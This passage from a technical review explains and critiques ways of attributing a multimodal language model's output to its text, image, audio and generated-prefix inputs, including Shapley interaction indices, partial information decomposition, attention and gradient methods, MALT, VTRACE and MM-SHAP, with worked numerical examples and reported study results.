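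Machine translation researchers met this problem in the 2010s, when systems that translated image captions using both the text and the image did hardly better than systems using the text alone. Some researchers concluded that the systems ignored the images. *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (Caglayan et al., 2019) suggested instead that the captions were complete enough to translate without the images.

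To test this, they hid words in the English captions and trained new systems on the incomplete text. They measured quality with METEOR, which scores a translation up to 100 by comparing it with a human one. With complete captions, the text-only system scored 70.6 for French and the systems with images scored 70.7 to 70.9, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Hiding the colour words, about 3% of the text, gave systems with images a small but significant advantage. In the 247 test captions with a hidden colour word, the text-only system got 32.5% of colours right, and the best systems with images got 44.5%. For a caption about a girl covering her face with a towel, the text-only system guessed that the towel was white, while a system with the image correctly wrote blue.

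When Caglayan and colleagues hid the main nouns for things in the picture, about 26% of the text, images raised METEOR scores by up to 4.2 points for French, 2.7 for German and 1.7 for Czech. They also gave the trained systems the wrong images, which lowered one system's score by 0.7 points with complete captions and by 6.4 points with only the first four words of each caption.

The systems were retrained each time, so the experiment shows that a system can learn to rely on pictures when its text is incomplete. It doesn't show whether a system trained on complete captions would rely on the picture if someone deleted a word.

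Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, come closer to that question, since they use one fixed model, Qwen3.5-9B, with and without the image. They sorted English sentences by whether the text settles the meaning, then had the model translate them into Chinese. Quality here is COMET, a learned score on which higher is better:

| Type of sentence | Text only | With image |
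|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity | 89.19 | 89.51 |
| Ambiguous word, settled by the text | 87.31 | 87.45 |
| Ambiguous word, settled only by the image | 82.79 | 86.85 |

For "The dummies need to be cleaned", the model wrote about mannequins without the picture and babies' dummies with it. Wang and colleagues kept only ambiguous sentences whose pictures settle the meaning, so some gain in the last row is unsurprising. The small change in the middle row is more informative because it shows that an ambiguous word like "pitcher" doesn't make the picture useful if "baseball" is next to it.

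The benefit may also depend on the kind of text. *ImgMT* (2026) cites experiments by Guerra and Khrapunova in which relevant images helped with sentences chosen for their ambiguity but did not consistently help with material such as technical documentation.

### Measuring joint effects

A single score per input has no place for the fact that "banana" helps only when "colour" and the photograph are both there. The Shapley interaction index gives a score to each pair. For inputs i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the joint effect is

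Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

This is zero when the pair's combined effect equals the sum of the separate ones. The index is a weighted average over all such coalitions:

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(S)

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. With three inputs there are only two coalitions to average, one without the third input and one with it, and each has a weight of ½:

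| Pair | Δ without the third input | Δ with the third input | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "banana" and photograph | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| "colour" and photograph | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| "banana" and "colour" | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

"Banana" has a Shapley value of zero but a considerable positive interaction with the photograph. However, the index is also an average, and the −0.25 combines positive and negative values.

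A negative index can also mean different things. The caption and photograph that give 4 nats whether used alone or together agree completely, and their index is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. Two inputs that contradict each other can have the same index.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) estimates this index for every pair of image patch and text token. The paper tests the method on models that choose an answer from a list or score how well a caption fits a picture, so the results don't come from generated text. The tests used 500 examples from each of four datasets, with each image divided into 49 patches.

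The main summary of these interactions is the synergy ratio, the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of the absolute values of all interactions. A high ratio doesn't indicate a correct answer. Asked whether two dogs were both white, the model correctly answered "no" with a ratio of 0.41. Asked the colour of a bottle top in a fridge, it wrongly answered "orange" with a ratio of 0.62, and the heatmap showed strong positive interactions with colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge.

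The average ratios are less impressive than the examples, ranging from 0.515 to 0.558 across the four datasets. If the individual estimates were mostly noise, the ratio would also be close to 0.5, because positive and negative values would roughly balance. The best evidence against pure noise comes from photographs of patients with rare diseases, where the ratio averaged 0.61 for a syndrome with very distinctive facial features, 0.59 for a more variable one and 0.54 for one with few facial signs.

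The paper's printed formula also has an extra factor of ½, which would give 0.375 for "banana" and the photograph but doesn't affect the ratios. More seriously, the printed algorithm picks coalitions uniformly from all subsets, most of which contain about half the inputs, whereas the index gives every coalition size the same total weight. Wang and Wang mention stratifying the sample by size, which could correct this if they also weighted the results properly.

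### Separating shared information from joint information

Partial information decomposition (PID) addresses the ambiguity of a negative interaction. It works on a whole dataset and splits the mutual information between the inputs and the model's answer into four parts. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) writes it as

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

Here V is the image, L the text and Y the answer. R is redundant information, which either source supplies alone. U_V and U_L are the information unique to the image and to the text, respectively. S is synergy, the information that only the combination supplies. If the question is whether a caption matches a picture, the picture and the caption may each reveal nothing about the answer alone, in which case all the information is synergy.

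The image alone supplies R + U_V and the text alone supplies R + U_L. Subtracting both from the total leaves S − R. An ordinary interaction measure captures only this difference, so a value of zero could mean no synergy and no redundancy, or large, equal amounts of both.

Separating them takes an extra rule because there are four unknowns but only three measurable quantities. The usual rule is to consider every hypothetical dataset that keeps the real frequencies of image-answer pairs and text-answer pairs but may match images with texts differently. The lowest total information in any of these datasets is the amount the image and text can supply without being specially combined. Synergy is the real total minus this minimum.

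Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied this to 26 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran each model with both inputs, then replaced the text or the image with random noise of a similar scale. Redundancy and unique visual information were small throughout. On two benchmarks, which test general visual reasoning and invented objects, models with more synergy tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. On the other two, including one with medical questions, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.43.

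The small amount of unique visual information is probably due more to the test than to the models. Without the question and the options, a picture can't show whether the answer is A or C. Almost anything the model reads from the image therefore counts as synergy, even when the task is only to name an object.

This also affects the check by Xiu and colleagues, who removed the image and found that accuracy fell most for models with high synergy, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on the first two benchmarks. An image adds U_V + S to the information in the text, and U_V is close to zero, so the added information is almost all S. The correlations confirm that the estimates follow the models' reliance on images, but they can't show that the models combine the two sources in any deeper way.

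Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, avoid the problem by keeping the question in place and decomposing only what video and audio add to it. They tested three models on questions about music videos. On the questions meant to require both sight and sound, the results were:

| Model | Video only | Audio only | Synergy | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
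|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Synergy was only 10–13% of the total, and redundancy was almost zero. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at combining sight and sound. Another possible reason for the low synergy is that many of these questions did not require both, since accuracy fell by at most 4 points without audio (last column).

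The decomposition was also used to choose training examples for models that read text and images. Giving more weight to examples where the text and image seemed useful together, but the model showed little synergy, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the MMStar benchmark from 62.0 to 64.3, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The same procedure lowered Gemma 3 12B's score from 56.2 to 54.3. Gemma already relied mostly on text, and the extra weight did not change that.

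*GeoPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the four parts in the model's internal vectors instead. It finds the main directions in which image tokens and text tokens each vary. Image and text directions that nearly coincide count as shared, and image directions at right angles to the text directions count as unique to vision. For synergy, it measures how much more information the remaining directions carry about the answer when each question is paired with its own image than when the images are shuffled.

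Strengthening the vision-only directions raised accuracy by an average of 7.63% relative to each starting score, across 22 models and 14 benchmarks, which is useful evidence that these directions matter to the output. However, Kim and colleagues calculate each of the four numbers separately, so they are not a strict decomposition. They need not add up to the total, and synergy can be negative.

### Making the calculation affordable

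Computing an exact Shapley value requires evaluating every coalition of inputs, and n inputs form 2ⁿ coalitions. Twenty words form about a million coalitions, and twenty prompt tokens plus the 256 image tokens that Gemma 3 uses form about 10⁸³.

The simplest remedy is to sample random orders. In the banana example, the effect of "banana" varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. With 100 random orders, its estimated score would typically be off by about 0.05 nats, and halving that error would take 400 orders. Each order needs about one model run per token, so 100 orders of 276 tokens would take about 27,600 runs.

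KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for one number per input such that adding up the numbers for the inputs in place predicts the gain of each coalition as closely as possible:

v(S) ≈ φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the inputs i in S

The prediction has to be exact for the empty input and the full one. Every other coalition gets the weight

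w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With 20 inputs, a coalition of one counts about 49,000 times as much as a coalition of ten.

With three inputs, all six partial coalitions have the same weight, and the best fit is 3 for "colour", 0 for "banana" and 2.5 for the photograph. These are the Shapley values again, because the weights are designed to produce them. A sum of separate scores can't represent the expectation that bananas are yellow, so the fit predicts a gain of 3 for "colour" and "banana" together, when the true gain is 2. In practice, one fits the regression to a sample of coalitions, which gives approximate Shapley values.

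Grouping tokens also reduces the number of model runs. Pollard and Wray treat each whole word and each video frame as one input, and still need 5,000 coalitions per question for videos of up to 180 frames. Larger groups are easier to read, but grouping can change the scores. If "colour" and "banana" form a single input called the prompt, the prompt alone gains 2 nats, the photograph alone gains 2, and the two together gain 5.5. Each then has a Shapley value of 2.75. Splitting the prompt into words lowers the photograph's score to 2.5, although the model and the picture are the same. Methods such as MM-SHAP, which add up scores by modality, also depend on how the input is divided.

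*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that first scores whole sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. To score these units, it can remove them one at a time, compute a local version of Shapley values, or fit a regression similar to KernelSHAP's, removing only a few units at once. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units.

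They tested the rankings by deleting the top-ranked text and measuring how far the original answer's score fell. On news summaries from a small model, the area under the resulting curve was 13.8 with local Shapley values, 13.6 with the regression and 13.1 with one-at-a-time removal. An existing Shapley method that divides text into spans of tokens scored 9.4. One-at-a-time removal was close to the best method in all eight combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that the more compute-intensive methods add little for ranking alone.

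MExGen also works when a service returns text without probabilities. Teacher forcing is then impossible, so the model writes a new answer to each reduced input, and a separate program measures how similar the new answer is to the original one. One option, BERTScore, compares the words of the two answers using vectors from another language model. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, BERTScore came closest to the results from log-probabilities, but the rank correlation was only 0.58 on the news summaries and 0.47 on a question-answering task.

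In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced its summary, and 35% chose the log-probability version. The participants could judge only how plausible the explanations seemed, since they could not see what the model depended on.

Similarity scores also miss changes in probability that leave the text the same. If deleting "banana" lowers the log-probability of "green" by 0.5 nats but the model still writes "green", "banana" scores zero.

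## Tracing contributions inside the network

The gains, Shapley values and integrated gradients in earlier sections all compare the real input with one that has something missing. Other methods run the model only on the real input. They compute scores from the values the network produces while generating a word (the forward pass), or from gradients computed back from that word (the backward pass). This avoids thousands of extra runs and the need to choose a replacement for a missing picture.

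These methods rely on the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts, which both add their results to the existing vectors. Attention brings in information from other tokens, usually only earlier ones in a language model. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model compares the latest token's vector with a vector for every word in its vocabulary to produce the logits.

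### Why attention weights are not contributions

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It also computes a "value" vector from each token, containing the content to pass on. The head's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its token's weight. Attention weights are easy to extract and draw over a photograph, so people often use them to explain a model's answer.

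Suppose one head has these invented numbers just before the model writes "dog". The effect of a value is how much it would add to a word's logit at a weight of 1:

| Token | Weight | Effect on "dog" | Effect on "cat" | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch showing the dog | 0.30 | 4 | −2 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| "animal" | 0.10 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
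| Total | 1.00 | | | 1.5 | −0.3 |

The marker has the largest weight but contributes nothing, because its value has no effect on either word. The weights also can't show that the patch raises "dog" and lowers "cat". As Cascone and colleagues point out, the model computes the weights before it chooses a word, so they are the same for every candidate.

Real models also put large weights on tokens with little content. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) asked models to name the fruit in a photograph and then solve an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. In one example, LLaVA-OneVision 7B put about 30% of its attention on the first token, a formatting marker. When attention to that marker was blocked, the share of fruits named correctly rose from 64.9% to 71.1%.

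*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared attention weights with the heads' measured effects. The study used 200 photographs whose main object LLaVA-1.5-7B had named correctly. For each photograph, the researchers cut off many combinations of heads from the image and fitted a regression to estimate each head's effect on the answer's logit, much as KernelSHAP does for inputs. Testing heads one at a time would have missed most of these effects, because other heads can make up for a missing one. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the logit.

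The attention weight a head put on the image did not correlate significantly with the head's estimated effect. Attention weights correlated more strongly with how much each image token mattered (0.70), but many tokens with high weights were unnecessary. An attention map may therefore show roughly where the object is but also mark many patches that the answer didn't need.

Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector would lower the score of a marker with a short value, but the length has no sign and is the same for every candidate word. Attention Rollout can follow indirect routes by combining the weights across layers, but it still ignores the values.

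### Adding gradients

A gradient can make a score specific to one output word. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) take the gradient of an output word's logit with respect to each token's vector and add up the absolute values of its components. They then sum these token scores separately over the image, the prompt and the generated prefix to measure each source's influence. When the text dominates, their system strengthens the influence of the image to reduce invented content.

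This measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes, which is different from a contribution. The scores are never negative and don't add up to the logit. Their scale also varies between models. Wang and colleagues ended responses that had drifted away from the picture by setting a minimum share for the image, which ranged from 2.5% for one model to 25% for another.

GLIMPSE, by Shen, takes the gradient with respect to the attention weights instead. In the one-head example, the gradient of the "dog" logit with respect to the patch's weight is 4, the effect of its value. Multiplying it by the weight gives the contribution of 1.2. GLIMPSE builds on this product in five steps:

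1. In each head, multiply every attention weight by its gradient and set negative results to zero.
2. Combine the heads in each layer, giving more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradient is positive. Rescale the scores for each receiving token to add up to 1.
3. Give each layer a weight, α, that grows with the size of its gradients and with its depth.
4. Pass the scores up through the layers. Starting with a table R in which each token is relevant only to itself, replace R with R + (I + αE)R at every layer, where E holds the layer's scores from step 2 and I is the identity matrix.
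5. For a map of the whole response, take a weighted average of the maps for its words.

Step 4 accounts for indirect routes, such as from a patch to a prompt word and from there to the answer. The printed formula also doubles the existing scores at every layer, which has the same effect on the final ranking as halving each α.

After step 1, a patch that made "dog" less likely looks the same as one that had no effect. Step 2 removes the overall strength of the support, so the results are relative scores. Shen chose to favor later layers in step 3 on the grounds that they represent meaning better. This preference doesn't come from the model's computation.

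The weights in step 5 differ between the two maps that GLIMPSE produces. In the image map, a generated word gets more weight if it is closely linked to the prompt, and in the prompt map if it is closely linked to the image. This suits questions about a picture. But if a model mentions a detail that the prompt didn't ask about, the words describing it may get little weight in the image map even if they came entirely from the picture.

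Shen also offers a version of the word scores that moves relevance from words such as "is" to the content words they belong with. This makes the display easier to read, but Shen leaves it out of the overall maps because words like "is" matter to the model's predictions. The main evidence for GLIMPSE is that it agrees with where people look, which supports its plausibility more than its faithfulness.

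### Passing the logit backwards

Relevance propagation divides the logit among the quantities that produced it, then divides each share in the same way until it reaches the input. Sums are simple to divide. If 5 is the sum of 3 and 2, the parts receive 3 and 2. Products have no such natural division, since neither factor alone in 2 × 3 produces any part of the 6.

As Cascone and colleagues describe it, AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. An attention head multiplies a weight by a value, so half of the relevance goes to the value and half to the vectors that determined the weight. A token can therefore receive relevance for directing attention as well as for its content.

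ALTI-Logit treats the logit as a sum of the updates that the layers add to the final vector. It traces the attention updates back to the input tokens by estimating how each layer mixes the tokens' information. It keeps the MLP updates separate and does not attribute them to any token.

Cascone and colleagues applied both methods to three models that process video with sound. The input tokens' scores added up to a median of 18–33% of the logit with AttnLRP and 12–54% with ALTI-Logit, depending on the model. AttnLRP loses part of the total at the step that computes attention weights, and constants built into the network can absorb more.

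### How MALT splits a logit

MALT (Multimodal Attribution via Logit Tracing), which Cascone and colleagues introduced in November 2026, accounts for the whole logit:

logit = C_V + C_A + C_Q + C_G + C_K + E + ε

The first four terms are the contributions of video, audio, the prompt and the generated prefix, and each can be negative. C_K contains the contributions that don't come from any of these sources. E is what remains of the vector that entered the first layer at the position making the prediction. The last term, ε, is rounding error.

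MALT begins with an ordinary run of the model on the finished caption and treats three sets of numbers from that run as constants:

- the attention weights
- the numbers by which the network divides vectors to keep their size under control
- the gates in the MLPs, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the signals passing through

When these are held constant, attention is a weighted sum of values and an MLP is a sum of products of pairs of numbers, so both can be divided exactly.

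Let x be the final vector at the position that predicts the word. There is a direction R for which the product R · x equals the word's logit. MALT works down from the last layer to the first, and in each layer it does the following:

1. It rewrites the MLP's part of the logit as a direction multiplied by the MLP's input, and adds this direction to R. The rewriting is exact because, for a sum of products of pairs, half the gradient multiplied by the input gives back the original amount. For example, half the gradient of 3x² is 3x, and multiplying by x gives 3x² again.
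2. The vector is now the sum of what entered the layer and what attention added. MALT splits the attention part by token, multiplying each weight by the effect of the token's value, as in the one-head table, and credits the results to the tokens' sources.
3. It passes the rest of the logit down to the layer below.

At every layer, the amount received equals the amount credited plus the amount passed down, so the parts have to add up to the logit. For a two-layer model with an image and no sound, a logit of 12 might divide like this:

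| | Image | Prompt | Generated prefix | Non-source | Passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 receives 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Layer 1 receives 7 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Final terms | 7 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The last 1 is E, and the five final terms add up to 12. In practice, computers round the numbers, so the sum of the parts can differ slightly from the logit. Over 74,771 tokens generated by nine models, the average difference was 0.041 logit units, or 0.11%.

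The non-source term C_K includes contributions from formatting and other text before the first video or audio token, and from biases, which are constants that some models add to every value vector. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it passes on the full bias however it distributes them. The bias therefore can't be attributed to any particular token.

C_K made up 38–88% of the logit in the six models with such biases and 13–22% in the three without them. The highest figure, 88%, was for MiniCPM-o 2.6 on words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby". For those words, video contributed 23% of the logit, the prompt 12% and audio 3%, while the generated prefix subtracted 26%.

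A large non-source share matters less than its size suggests, because MALT compares a word with its strongest alternative by subtracting the two logits term by term, which cancels whatever the words share. In the one-head table, this gives the patch 1.8 and "animal" zero. But C_K doesn't always cancel. For words describing sounds, such as "crying", C_K favoured the chosen word by the largest amount more often than any other term did in five of the nine models. In those cases, MALT can't identify which input was responsible.

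C_K depends on the input, despite its name. The biases are constant, but their effect on the logit depends on the gates and other numbers that the input determines. When Cascone and colleagues blacked out the video in MiniCPM-o 2.6, C_K fell by an average of 12.5 logit units for words naming sound sources, almost as much as the video term did (13.2).

### Many divisions have the right sum

A method that credited the whole logit to the first token would also give contributions that add up exactly. Cascone and colleagues likewise say that their small error shows only that the arithmetic is accurate.

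When two parts of a vector multiply each other, MALT's rule for MLPs assigns half of the product to each. Other divisions would also preserve the total. The equal split matches the Shapley value within one MLP whose gates are constant, but it doesn't make the final scores Shapley values for the whole network.

Cascone and colleagues tried a range of divisions. From one extreme to the other, the generated prefix's share for words describing sounds in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B rose from 5% to 28%, while the non-source share fell from 59% to 23%. Estimates of how much this model relies on its own earlier words therefore depend heavily on the division, even though the contributions add up exactly under each one. The comparison between video and audio is more reliable, since video contributed more than audio in every model under every division they tried.

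Treating the attention weights as constants is also a choice. If someone asks "What is on the left?", the word "left" may direct the model's attention to that side of the picture. MALT credits the patches there for the content they supply but gives "left" no credit for selecting them, although changing "left" to "right" could change the answer. AttnLRP would give "left" some credit, but its rule of splitting credit equally between the factors of a product is also a convention.

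### The position read and the origin of the information

MALT credits the token whose vector supplies a value. By the middle layers, however, that vector may contain information from earlier tokens.

Suppose the photograph comes before the prompt "Which animal". While processing the prompt, the model copies information about the dog from a patch into the vector for "animal". Later, when it predicts "dog", it takes 1 logit unit from the patch and 2 from "animal". If 1.5 of those 2 units depend on what "animal" received from the patch, the two ways of counting give:

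| | By position read | By origin |
|---|---|---|
| Patch showing the dog | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| "animal" | 2.0 | 0.5 |

If credit is assigned by token position, the model seems to have relied mainly on the question, even though most of the information came from the picture. This depends on the order of the input. If the question came first, the token "animal" could not contain anything from the picture, because attention in these models passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

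Counting by origin is harder to define than it looks in the table, because the word "animal" may have determined which details its vector took from the patch. The 1.5 units could therefore be a joint effect of the word and the patch.

Kim and colleagues found this kind of relay in LLaVA-1.5-7B, though in less obvious places than a word like "animal". Their prompt ended with "ASSISTANT:", which marks the start of the model's turn. Most of the image information went to parts of this label and the final colon, and very little went to the words of the question. In a version of the model reduced to its most important heads, these few tokens were enough to keep 97.7% of the image's effect on the answer. A method that counts by position would credit the prompt for whatever the model took from "ASSISTANT", although the label itself has no information about the picture.

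The same problem occurs within the image. Kim and colleagues found that some background patches helped the model name the main object, while many patches on the object itself did not. This may be because the visual encoder stores information about the whole scene in background patches. If so, a high score on a patch of sky doesn't mean that the model relied on how the sky looks.

Gupta and colleagues tested for relays by blocking attention in two ways at the moment when the model named the fruit. One way blocked only the latest token from the image. The other blocked every token after the image, so that earlier words couldn't pass anything on. The table shows the percentage of fruits named correctly:

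| Model | No blocking | Latest token blocked | All later tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 |

In the two larger models, the full block reduced accuracy much more, which suggests that text tokens had been passing on information from the image. The smaller models don't show this pattern. With only its latest token blocked, the smallest one more often said there was no fruit or answered with a noun from the puzzle, as in "the fruit in the image is money". Accuracy is also an imperfect measure here, because a model without any image can sometimes guess "apple" or "banana" correctly.

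Relays matter most when a model writes out its reasoning. In *FG-TRACER*, Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between groups of tokens in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the response fell. They took the geometric mean over the response's tokens, which amounts to expressing a mean gain as a percentage. Without this step, a 5% fall in each token's probability would appear as a 99.8% fall for a 125-token answer.

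When three models reasoned step by step about charts, the image contributed throughout the reasoning, but the final answer came mainly from the text they had written. For example, a model asked whether the value for Gabon is higher than the value for Tonga can copy both values into its reasoning and then answer "Yes" from the copies. If each position were scored by its contribution to "Yes", most of the total would go to the model's own words, which could make the chart seem almost irrelevant.

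### Adding up every path with VTRACE

VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, tries to follow information through these relays. It begins with a matrix W that has a row and a column for every token in the image, prompt and response. The entry W_ij estimates how much token i contributes directly to the vector of a later token j:

W_ij = average over layers of max(0, Σ a_ji (f̃_i · Δ_j)) / |Δ_j|

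The sum runs over the heads. Here a_ji is the attention weight from token j to token i, and Δ_j is the total that attention adds to token j's vector in that layer. The vector f̃_i is the content that token i supplies, minus the average content supplied by all input tokens of the same modality. An entry is large if f̃_i points in the same direction as Δ_j.

Subtracting the average stops features common to all image tokens from raising every patch's score. Suppose four patches have equal attention weights, and matching their full content against the update gives 5, 5, 5 and 9. The average is 6, so subtracting it leaves −1, −1, −1 and 3, and only the last patch gets a positive score. Subtraction also removes information present in every patch, so if fog fills a photograph and the model answers "foggy", the patches could all score close to zero.

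VTRACE then divides W by its largest entry and adds up all the paths from one token to another. Take the officer's cap again, whose evidence travels partly through "wearing" and "badge". With invented weights, the paths to the answer are:

| Path from the cap | Strength |
|---|---|
| Straight to the answer | 0.10 |
| Through "wearing" | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Through "badge" | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Through "wearing", then "badge" | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
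| Total | 0.55 |

The direct path accounts for less than a fifth of the total, and even the strongest single path accounts for little more than a third. Each additional word between the start and end of a path doubles the number of possible paths, so listing them all is impossible for a response of ordinary length.

Matrix multiplication solves this. With Ŵ for the rescaled matrix, the entries of Ŵ² are the sums over all two-step paths, those of Ŵ³ the sums over all three-step paths, and so on. Every path moves forward in the sequence, so with T tokens no path has more than T − 1 steps, and Ŵ^T is zero. The sum of all paths is therefore

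R = Ŵ + Ŵ² + … + Ŵ^(T−1) = (I − Ŵ)⁻¹ − I

This follows from multiplying I + Ŵ + … + Ŵ^(T−1) by I − Ŵ. The middle terms cancel, leaving I − Ŵ^T, which equals I because Ŵ^T is zero. The sum is therefore the inverse of I − Ŵ, and subtracting I removes the zero-step "path" from each token to itself. The method can discount longer paths, but Yuan and colleagues don't do so by default.

In their real example of the officer, direct attribution ranked the cap only 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. This is one selected picture, but the full sum also did better than direct attribution alone in their removal tests.

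Counting all paths favours tokens near the start of the sequence, because they have more paths to the answer. If every token had a direct weight of 0.01 on every later token, a source 500 tokens before the answer would score about 130 times as high as one 10 tokens before it. Real weights are very uneven, so the effect may be much smaller, but it favours images that come before the text and, within an image, the patches that come first in the sequence.

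The final score doesn't fully separate origin from relay either. For each token r it is

u_r = (1 + In_r) × Out_r

where In_r is the total strength of paths that reach r from earlier tokens, and Out_r is the total from r to the chosen output. This counts the paths that start at r as well as those that pass through it.

Suppose a patch has a direct weight of 0.5 on "animal" and 0.1 on the answer, and "animal" has a direct weight of 0.4 on the answer. The patch scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and "animal" scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Both scores include the 0.2 that passes from the patch through "animal", and the word still ranks higher. Yuan and colleagues later rescale all image scores together, using the measured effect of removing each modality. This changes how patches rank against words but not how patches rank against each other.

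The matrix is also not tied to the word's logit. It keeps only positive matches between vectors and leaves out the MLPs, so its scores have no unit and can't show that a patch made a word less likely. But the method is fast. Once computed, the matrix works for any part of the response, and scoring the whole response took a median of 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for a single span.

### How attention moves during a response

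Although attention weights are poor measures of contribution, changes in them can show when a model's attention shifts to a source. Gupta and colleagues tracked these changes in four models' fruit-and-puzzle responses. They averaged the weights over all heads and layers, then summed them separately for the image, the puzzle, the instructions and the words already written. They subtracted each total's average over all steps and examples, so a marker that always has a high weight ends up near zero.

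Attention to the image peaked when the models named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when they gave the number. When the instructions asked for the puzzle first, the order of the peaks reversed. Attention to the instructions rose at the start and again when the models moved from one task to the other. The models' attention to their own earlier words grew as the response went on.

The effect of blocking an input depended on when it was blocked. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, blocking the image during the opening words "The fruit in the image is" did not reduce accuracy on the fruit, but blocking it at the fruit's name reduced accuracy from 64.9% to 15.0%. Blocking the instructions at the change of task left the fruit answers intact, but the share of cases in which the model gave an answer to the puzzle fell from 83.9% to 0.2%.

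A peak in attention to the image can relate to the word the model has just written rather than the one it is about to write. After writing "strawberry", the model takes that word as input for the next step, and attention to the image stays high even if the next token is a full stop. An attention map for the full stop could therefore highlight the strawberry.

Gupta and colleagues also changed the attention weights directly. They gave models a picture and a caption that disagreed about an object's position or direction, and asked the models to report what was in each. LLaVA-OneVision 7B put most of its attention on the caption even when it was describing the picture, and reported both correctly in only 21.3% of cases. This rose to 49.8% when the researchers increased attention to each source just as the model began to report its content, but fell to 8.6% when they increased attention to the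 picture throughout the response.

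## The share credited to text and the share credited to the image

Many readers want a simpler summary than a score for every word and image patch. One such summary is the modality share, the fraction of the total contribution that goes to all inputs of one kind, such as text or images. A statement like "this answer came 80% from the text" is easy to understand, but the percentage depends on how one groups the inputs, counts them and treats negative scores.

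### MM-SHAP

Researchers used to judge how much a model relied on pictures by how far its accuracy fell without them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object that this fails when the model is wrong. If a model misreads a picture and answers wrongly, and also answers wrongly without the picture, its accuracy doesn't change, so the picture seems to have had no effect even though it may have determined the first answer.

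MM-SHAP starts with a Shapley value φ for each text token and image patch. It then adds up the absolute values for each modality:

Φ_T = Σ |φⱼ| over the text tokens

Φ_I = Σ |φⱼ| over the image patches

text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

image share = Φ_I / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

Parcalabescu and Frank ignore the signs of the scores because they want to know whether a token affects the output in either direction. Two patches with scores of 2 and −2 therefore count together as 4. An image can have a high share even if it mostly made the answer less likely.

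They first applied MM-SHAP to six models from 2019–2021 that score how well a caption fits a picture or choose an answer, but don't write text. On VALSE, a benchmark that tests whether models notice small errors in captions, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and 56–62% for four versions of ALBEF. In 2021, Gat and colleagues had concluded that such models rely more on text, while Stella Frank and colleagues had found that vision matters more. The MM-SHAP results suggest that which input matters more depends on the model.

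The share credited to text also differs between tasks. LXMERT's was 35.5% for photographs with their own captions, 62.8% for photographs with random captions and 51.5% for questions about pictures.

The shares had almost no correlation with accuracy. One version of ALBEF rejected every correct caption in VALSE and still had a text share of 62.4%, similar to versions that did much better.

### Shares for a generated answer

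When a model writes several words, each input has a separate Shapley value for each output token. Parcalabescu and Frank later extended MM-SHAP to this case in three steps:

1. For each output token t, divide every input's score by the sum of the absolute scores: rⱼₜ = φⱼₜ / Σᵢ |φᵢₜ|
2. Average each input's ratios over the T output tokens: r̄ⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ rⱼₜ
3. Take the absolute value of each average, add these up for each modality and divide by the total.

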